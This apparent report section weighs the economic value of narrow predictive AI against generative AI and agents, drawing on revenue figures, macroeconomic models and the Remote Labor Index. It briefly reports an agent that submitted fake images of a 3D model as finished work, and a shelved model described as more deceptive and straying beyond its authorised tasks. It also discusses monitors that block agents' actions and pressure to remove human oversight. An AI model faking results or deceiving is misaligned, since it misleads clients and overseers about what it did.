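Adding up uses in this way can easily exaggerate the total. A shop that sells 2% more because of better promotions takes some of those sales from other shops, so if every shop improves its promotions, the average gain is smaller. The total can also include the same saving twice, as when better demand forecasts and better pricing both reduce unsold stock.

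The figures also describe what AI could do if companies adopted it widely. The institute says they are "not forecasts for a particular period". It found that only about 20% of companies aware of AI were using it at scale or in a core part of their business. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in large estimates.

McKinsey's 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, updated the 2018 total and compared it with the new technology:

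| Report | Kind of AI | Potential value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning | $3.5–5.8 trillion |
| 2018 | All analytics, including deep learning | $9.5–15.4 trillion |
| 2023 | All analytics and AI except generative AI | $11.0–17.7 trillion |
| 2023 | Generative AI, 63 specific uses | $2.6–4.4 trillion |
| 2023 | Generative AI, including time saved across all other knowledge work | $6.1–7.9 trillion |

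On these figures, the older techniques are worth about four times as much as the 63 uses of generative AI, or about twice as much as generative AI on the broader measure. But the older category includes a lot of ordinary statistics that few people would call AI. In 2018, deep learning made up a little under 40% of the total. If its share was the same in 2023, it would be worth roughly $4–7 trillion, which is close to the broader figure for generative AI. The value of predictive machine learning is probably between that and the full $11.0–17.7 trillion, because it also includes methods other than deep learning, such as the decision trees that many banks use to detect fraud.

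The 2018 report tried to estimate how much deep learning adds to what older methods could already do. Deep learning improved on an existing technique in 69% of the uses and was the only technique that would work in just 16%. Depending on the industry, it added 30 to 128% to the value of the older techniques. Neither report makes the same comparison for agents. The 2018 estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which few companies were using then, so it excludes recommenders trained to keep users over the long term.

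### Advertising revenue

Advertising is probably the largest stream of revenue that depends directly on predictive machine learning. According to their annual results, Alphabet (Google's parent company) earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, and Meta earned about $196 billion.

The counterfactual value of the ranking models is the revenue that Alphabet and Meta would lose if they ranked ads in some simpler way. This is less than the full $491 billion, because advertisers pay mainly to reach billions of people, and newspapers and television sold advertising for decades without any model to match ads to viewers.

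*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for about 52% less than comparable ads shown to others. If the same were true of all advertising on Google and Meta, targeting would be worth roughly $250 billion a year to them.

The true figure is probably much lower. Google can choose a relevant ad for someone who searches for "running shoes" even if it knows nothing else about them. Prices would also probably fall by less if targeting disappeared everywhere than they do when only a few people opt out, because advertisers could no longer spend their money on people they can still target. The gain from the next improvement is smaller still. If a better ranking model raised Meta's advertising revenue by 3%, in line with the increase in conversions Meta has reported, the gain would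 be about $6 billion a year.

Advertising revenue also leaves out a lot of value. A bank's fraud model reduces losses but has no revenue of its own, and the public pays nothing for most weather forecasts. The $491 billion does not include what people gain from free services. In a 2017 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, the median American user would have needed about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. That figure values search as a whole, including the web pages it leads to, so it is far more than the value of a better ranking model.

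### Revenue from generative AI

The leading generative AI companies have much less revenue than the advertising platforms, but their revenue is growing much faster. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). In the third quarter its revenue was $17 billion, but it made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). At their third-quarter rate, the two companies together would have revenue of about $108 billion a year, a little over a fifth of what Alphabet and Meta earned from advertising in 2025.

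News reports often give larger figures because they use the run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. These figures can be unreliable. In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. By November the figure was about $50 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the change partly to different accounting. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would be only $40 billion.

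It is hard to tell how much of this money comes from agents. The clearest figure is for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Claude Code's revenue run rate at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total run rate that month was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code accounted for at least about 18%. The share from all agents was probably higher, because other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their own agents.

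Other evidence suggests that agents matter a lot to these businesses. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar called Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, which Blake credits partly to coding agents. Spending is more modest outside coding. Anthropic's business customers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each user who doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

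Even a precise figure for revenue from agents wouldn't measure their marginal gain. Suppose a company pays $200 a month for a programmer to use a coding agent, and would otherwise have paid $50 for a chatbot that suggests code. The agent brings in $200 of revenue, but only $150 of that is extra spending. The agent might also be worth far more than $200 to the company, or less.

### Consumer surplus from generative AI

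Revenue doesn't include consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, and only about a quarter of American users have access to a paid subscription. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $97 billion for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The main companies' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion.

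*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) multiplies 82 million users by $98 a month and by twelve months. The total equals about 0.33% of US GDP, although GDP doesn't count most of it.

In their later paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value at $116 billion for July 2025. This is higher than the earlier estimate only because it counts 99 million users instead of 82 million; both use the same value of $98 per user per month. The rise to $172 billion by March 2026 is better evidence that people had come to value the tools more. Of that $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, about $20 billion from new users, and the rest from the two combined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that valuations then fell slightly between March and July 2026, so they don't always rise as the models improve.

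Most of this surplus probably comes from chatbots, not agents. In the March survey, 84% of users said they used the tools to look for information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing. About 40% used them for technical help, such as coding, which could include some work by agents.

In 2024 the estimated consumer surplus was about 14 times the companies' American revenue. The ratio has probably fallen a lot since, given how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic have grown, but much of their revenue comes from businesses and other countries, so an exact comparison isn't possible. The surveys also leave out what employers gain. If a company pays $75 a month for a tool that saves an employee $300 worth of time, the other $225 isn't counted in the AI company's revenue. It isn't counted in the consumer surplus either, unless the employee shares in the gain.

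No one has produced a similar total for predictive machine learning. Estimating one by survey would be difficult because people don't choose to use a fraud-detection or ranking model, and many don't know that one exists. Netflix users could say how much they would need to be paid to give up the service, but not to have its titles ranked by popularity instead of by a model, unless they have tried both.

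### Effects on the whole economy

Before generative AI spread, Bughin and Seong (2018), who worked at McKinsey, simulated AI's effect on the world economy and estimated that it would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth until 2030. Their simulation covered machine learning and computer vision, but also virtual assistants and software that automates office routines.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, reached a far lower figure. The method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work:

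1. AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy, based on a study of what large language models can do.
2. Automating these tasks will be profitable within ten years for 23% of them, so AI will actually affect 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI will save 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of the cost.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the experiments behind the 27% used tasks that are easy to learn. Extra investment would bring the total rise in GDP to roughly 1%.

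The first and third numbers come from research on generative AI, but the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a narrow technology. In that study, building a system for one task was often too expensive to be worth it. A company can use a general language model for many tasks without building a new system for each, so the share of profitable tasks may be much higher. If that share were 50%, the productivity gain would be about 1.4%.

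Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's method but took different inputs from the research literature. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. So most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) covers only generative AI. It projects that the technology will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

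| Estimate | AI covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bughin and Seong | Several kinds, before generative AI | About 1.2 points of GDP growth a year to 2030 |
| Acemoglu | Mostly generative AI | At most 0.66% higher productivity after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Mostly generative AI | About 0.7 points of productivity growth a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Generative AI | 1.5% higher GDP by 2035 |

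The differences between the rows are weak evidence of whether predictive machine learning or generative AI is worth more. The estimate in the first row, for predictive machine learning, is many times larger than the others, but Aghion and Bunel's estimates differed tenfold when they changed the inputs and kept the same technology and method.

The three later estimates also provide little information about agents. They rely on early evidence about generative AI, such as experiments in which people used a chatbot to write documents or answer customers. They count savings on existing tasks, so they mostly leave out new products and faster scientific research. They add these gains to an economy that already includes the value of older systems such as ad ranking and fraud detection.

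### Accumulated value and new value

Predictive machine learning has almost certainly generated more revenue to date than generative AI. Alphabet and Meta have earned well over $2 trillion from advertising in the past ten years. Even if their ranking models account for only a tenth of that, it is over $200 billion, which is more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined have earned since they were founded.

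Generative AI, however, now seems to be adding revenue about as fast as the two largest advertising businesses, Alphabet and Meta, from a much smaller base. Alphabet's and Meta's combined advertising revenue rose by about $66 billion in 2025. Anthropic's run rate alone rose by $72 billion in ten months, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion by October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The two increases cover different periods, and a run rate is less reliable than a year's revenue.

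This growth may not last. OpenAI's run rate didn't grow in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's growth also slowed, to around 45% over the third quarter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

New value matters more for the incentives premise, because a company deciding what to build next cares about what the new system will earn. Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing capacity, and EconoTimes reports that about half is due by the end of 2030. These commitments show that the company expects demand for generative AI to keep growing, but that demand could be for chatbots rather than agents, since the same computers can run both.

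### How classification changes the totals

All these comparisons depend on which systems count as predictive and which as generative. Suppose a bank replaces its fraud model with a general language model that reads the details of a transaction and returns a score between 0 and 1. Judged by its output, the system is still predictive, but the bank's fees for it now count towards a generative AI company's revenue.

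Translation causes the opposite problem. eBay's 2014 system was narrow, but it produced text, which makes it generative by its output.

| Use | Output | Model | Plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees score a card payment | Score | Narrow | No |
| Language model scores a card payment | Score | General | No |
| eBay's 2014 system translates a title | Text | Narrow | No |
| Language model translates a contract | Text | General | No |
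| Coding agent fixes a program | Code | General | Yes |

The choice can change whether narrow systems account for most of the value. In a hypothetical economy, AI adds $100 billion a year: $40 billion from scoring, $20 billion from translation, $25 billion from chatbots that answer questions and $15 billion from agents. At first, narrow systems do all the scoring and translation, so they provide 60% of the value. General models then take over all the translation and half the scoring, with the same quality and cost. Narrow systems now provide only 20% of the value, although no one is better or worse off.

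Non-agentic systems provide 85% of the value both before and after the change. The objection to the incentives premise is therefore stronger if it is about non-agentic systems than if it is about narrow ones. McKinsey's totals for non-generative AI exclude chatbots that draft letters or translate contracts, so they understate how much of AI's potential value requires no agent.

Agents are also getting harder to separate from other systems in company accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and works through tasks in other programs. Rijo reports that users can now go from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. One subscription covers both, so even a complete breakdown of revenue by product wouldn't show how much customers pay for the planning.

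## How much agents would add to what narrow systems deliver

Sales figures don't isolate the value of planning, so the debate about what agents would add relies more on economic models, tests of agents, and arguments about how engineers could organise AI. The main arguments that agents would add little come from people who worry about advanced AI and want a safer way to get its benefits.

### AI without general agents

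*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a task that people want done. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything a generally intelligent agent could do. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. He argues that people get value from AI through its services, and that a general agent would add nothing compelling to them because it would only organise similar functions differently.

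Suppose a company wants a better bicycle brake. One system proposes designs, another simulates how each would wear, a third estimates each design's manufacturing cost, and an engineer chooses one. None of the systems needs a goal beyond producing its own output. Drexler argues that design work in general divides into subtasks like these, that human oversight adds value, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

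If Drexler is right, the marginal gain from agents stays close to zero however capable AI becomes. He still allows that people may build agents, which he treats as one class of product that provides services, and he warns that the other services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

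In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can do almost everything people are currently excited about, such as developing medicines, preventing road deaths and personalising education. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, would not add much for now, and he would gladly wait a couple of decades for it.

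Tegmark defines tool AI by whether people can control it. He counts driverless cars as tool AI even though they plan, and a more general agent would also qualify if people could reliably control it. He also writes that companies could make great profits from AGI once they learned to control it, so he evidently expects demand for it. That is why he wants governments to hold AGI back with safety standards instead of waiting for demand to fade.

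*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be general without being an agent. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Such a system could help design experiments just by predicting their results. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. One implies that a drug will work on 90% of cell samples, and the other implies 10%. Both theories imply that a second drug will work on half the samples. Testing the first drug would therefore give strong evidence about which theory is right, while testing the second would give none. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions like these make reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery.

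Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to check what agents do. If an agent proposed to disconnect part of a power grid, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set. This use assumes that somebody builds agents, and it could strengthen the incentive to build them by making them safer to deploy. Bengio and colleagues accept that many of the tasks people do require agency, and they promise only "many of the benefits" of AI without it. Scientist AI was still a research plan when they wrote, so nobody could compare its usefulness with an agent's.

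### Why people might build agents anyway

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agents, and the one he finds strongest is that planning is useful. A fraud model can learn from millions of past payments, but a company can't launch a new product a thousand times to see what works. It has to predict where each option would lead and choose the best one. Even a system that only answers questions may answer them better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. This could make it hard for Bengio and colleagues to keep a very powerful predictor free of planning.

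Developers may also build agents because doing so is the most efficient way to get something else they want. Many useful tasks have too little data to train a narrow system. Developers may do better to train one system that learns new tasks quickly, and the best way to do that may produce a system that plans. Carlsmith compares this to selling tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, companies have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would prefer fireproof ones. Finally, planning could develop by itself in a sophisticated system that engineers trained to do something else, such as predict text.

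Carlsmith is cautious about the argument from usefulness. People have often been wrong in saying that AI would need some human ability to do a task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with little broad understanding of what was going on, though driving might seem to require it. Carlsmith would be substantially comforted if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful.

Drexler's services could also form an agent when combined, since systems that don't plan individually can plan together. In Carlsmith's example, one system generates business plans, a second predicts each plan's effect on earnings, a third predicts whether people would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks.

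*Keep The Future Human*, an essay that favours narrow systems and passive question-answerers, also recommends combining components, but in ways that people can monitor and understand. That would be a safeguard as long as companies kept people involved. Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people as AI gets faster and their involvement slows it down more.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that a person who approves each decision in automated trading soon becomes the bottleneck. People can also make the results worse. When teams that combined people and programs played chess against each other, people at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of their human members' mistakes.

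Automation doesn't always require an agent. Systems that don't plan already block suspicious bank payments and choose ads on websites without a person approving each decision. A company needs an agent only if it wants to replace a person who does the planning.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns and computes more efficiently when it can choose which data to study and how long to work on a problem. That may be true, but choosing training examples is very different from pursuing objectives in the world, so a developer could get much of this benefit without building an agent in Carlsmith's sense.

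Branwen's other argument is that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also omits cost, since an agent that can do everything a tool can may be more expensive to run and supervise.

### How foundation models changed Drexler's picture

Drexler wrote just before developers began to rely on foundation models, which are expensive to train on a broad range of data but cheap to adapt to many tasks. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, illustrates the difference with an example. If developers had to start from scratch each time, automating each task might cost $1 trillion, and companies would automate the economy slowly, beginning with the most profitable tasks. A general model might instead cost $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first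 task would still cost $1 trillion, but ten tasks would cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion.

A developer that has already paid for a general model to answer questions and write code can turn it into an agent by paying only for extra training and software. Building agents can therefore be worthwhile even if they add much less value than the general model cost to build.

Barnett still expects some specialisation because general models cost more to run, though a system that does a chief executive's job may need to be as general as possible.

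A commenter on Barnett's post argued that a few laboratories with a few big models looked nothing like the modular world Drexler had described, and that AI was moving toward agents. Barnett replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was still the kind of bounded service Drexler had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell agents too, so the commenter was right about the direction, although most people still seem to use their products as services.

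### When a small gain is enough

Suppose narrow systems are worth $100 million a year to an industry, and agents would add $10 million and cost $3 million. Narrow systems would then provide 91% of the total value, but someone would still build the agents, because they would bring in $7 million more than they cost.

The incentive does disappear under some conditions (all figures are in millions of dollars a year):

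| Situation | Value agents add | Cost of agents | Damage the builder expects to pay for | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Narrow systems take over most of what agents would add | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Builder pays for all damage | 10 | 3 | 20 | −13 |
| Builder goes bankrupt after a disaster | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The second row is Drexler's case. Agents could still do everything they did before, but better services leave them little to add.

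The last two rows are about liability. Suppose the agents have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a builder that had to pay for all of it would not build them. But a builder with assets of $2 billion can't pay more than that. It expects to pay only $2 million a year, so building the agents is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could fix this if the premium reflected the full $20 million.

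Coordinated restraint can also remove the incentive, but it is hard to maintain. Suppose five companies can each build the agents, and the damage from each company's agents would fall equally on all five. A company that builds gains $7 million and bears $4 million of the damage its own agents are expected to do, so it comes out $3 million ahead whatever the others do. If all five build, each gains $7 million but bears $20 million of expected damage. All five would be better off if none built, but each could gain $3 million by breaking an agreement not to build.

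Tegmark is more optimistic about countries than this example suggests. He expects the United States and China to restrain their own companies out of self-interest, and then to press other countries to do the same. In the example, this would mean that a builder suffers more than $7 million of damage from its own agents, and so has a reason to stop even if the others don't. That is plausible if the danger is losing control of AGI, which would hurt the country that built it as much as anyone, but less plausible for ordinary agents whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

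All these conditions are easier to meet when the marginal gain is small. A tax of $8 million a year would be enough to stop the agents in this example, but it would make little difference if they added $100 million. So the objection from narrow systems could matter for policy even if it fails as a prediction that nobody will build agents.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the extra gain from agents across a whole economy by comparing two hypothetical futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can completely replace workers and researchers, and companies can make as many copies as their computers can run.

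In Tool World, the economy's output, *Y*, is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *H*)^0.65,

where *K* is the stock of buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *H* is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*H* + *ωN*))^0.65,

where *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is how many people's work each one does. If there are 100 workers and 50 agents that each do the work of two people, the agents double the amount of labour. Output rises by 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), even before the economy adds any machines or technology.

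The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware. Companies invest part of their output in hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. More output therefore pays for more agents, which produce more output. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports.

Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

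Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI-related quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations:

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's on average, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large (1.046²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰). Even that gain is large enough that developers would have a strong incentive to build agents if they captured only a small part of it.

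However, much of the gap follows from how Sytsma set up the two worlds. The number of workers in Tool World can grow only as fast as the population, at 0.5 to 0.7% a year, while Agent World can add workers by buying computers. Sytsma calls the faster growth "unsurprising" for this reason. The model also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, so tasks that only people can do never hold up the agents' work.

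Another limit is that AI tools in the model's Tool World raise output only by helping researchers, with no direct effect on the production of goods and services. A bank's fraud model, a translation system or a better way to rank ads would therefore add nothing to output unless it led to new technology. This helps explain why two decades of AI tools make the modeled economy only 3% larger. Narrow systems that worked directly in production would raise output in both worlds, and the gap between them would shrink wherever those systems did work that agents would otherwise have done.

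In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew faster, though only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The reason is probably that, in the model's equations, AI tools help human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World. For example, with 1,000 human researchers and tools that make them 50% more productive, Tool World does the work of 1,500 people. An Agent World with the same researchers and 20 agents worth ten people each does the work of only 1,200. A real economy could use both tools and agents, so these runs are weak evidence that agents could make growth slower.

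The simulations also assume that each agent does the work of at least one person, and Sytsma notes that the AI systems of 2025 may fall short of that. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can run best predicts the gap, but there is no direct evidence for this number, and the highest value used is 1,000 times the lowest. The gains also depend on agents replacing nearly all researchers. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, while economies where they made up at least 90% were growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

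Finally, Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. To make up for the growth it gives up by 2045, Tool World would need other advantages, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A government that saw a serious risk of catastrophe might easily value safety that highly, but a company might not, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

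The RAND study therefore shows that agents would be extremely valuable if they could safely do everything people do, but not how close they are to doing so or how much narrow systems could achieve in the meantime.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much of people's work agents can do. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how it works. The index consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with a client's instructions and files, and a typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

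The best results have risen very quickly:

| Date | AI system | Share of projects acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

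The rise reflects changes in the testing as well as better models. In the July tests, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed every remaining project.

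The index is relevant to how much agents would add because professionals already have narrow tools. A tool that removes noise from a recording can help a sound editor, but it can't read a client's instructions and deliver a finished soundtrack. An agent that does the whole job therefore adds something those tools don't.

The projects were worth about $600 each on average, which allows a rough estimate of the success rate an agent needs to save clients money. If an agent costs $150 per attempt and the client hires a professional for $600 whenever it fails, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 25%. At 16.1%, the client saves an average of $97 in professional fees, which is less than the agent costs. At 41.3%, the client saves $248 and comes out $98 ahead. A fairly small improvement in agents can therefore create demand where there was none.

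The client also has to check the work, and if this costs more than $98 per project, the gain disappears even at 41.3%. Checking can be difficult, too. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. When the researchers tried AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. The calculation may also overstate the gain because it uses the average price, and agents may succeed mostly on cheaper projects.

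Agents do less well when judged by a particular employer's standards. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that falls short of that standard can still be worth paying for, but someone will have to correct its work, which makes it more like a tool than like the independent workers in Sytsma's Agent World.

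### Demand, proteins and delayed releases

*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Anthropic's revenue from its coding agent supports this, at least for programming. Evidence from freelance work is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. This shows demand for people who can use AI, and perhaps for agents, but the extra hours suggest that people still do much of the work.

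Narrow systems can also make agents more valuable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, designs from GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five target proteins, but specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Suppose a general model working alone finds a useful protein in 5% of attempts, a specialised model finds one in 10%, and the two together find one in 20%. Adding the general model to the specialised one then raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, twice the 5% it achieves alone. A laboratory that already had the specialised model would therefore have more reason to buy the general one than a laboratory without it. OpenAI's results don't show whether the real success rates follow this pattern, because finding out would require testing each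 model separately and then both together.

Safety problems have reduced the incentive to release some general models, at least temporarily. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said that its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases.

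Such delays show that a developer will sometimes give up revenue because of what a model might do. But this delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The incentive would disappear only if the expected cost of unsafe agents stayed above what they earned, even after developers had spent more on making them safe.
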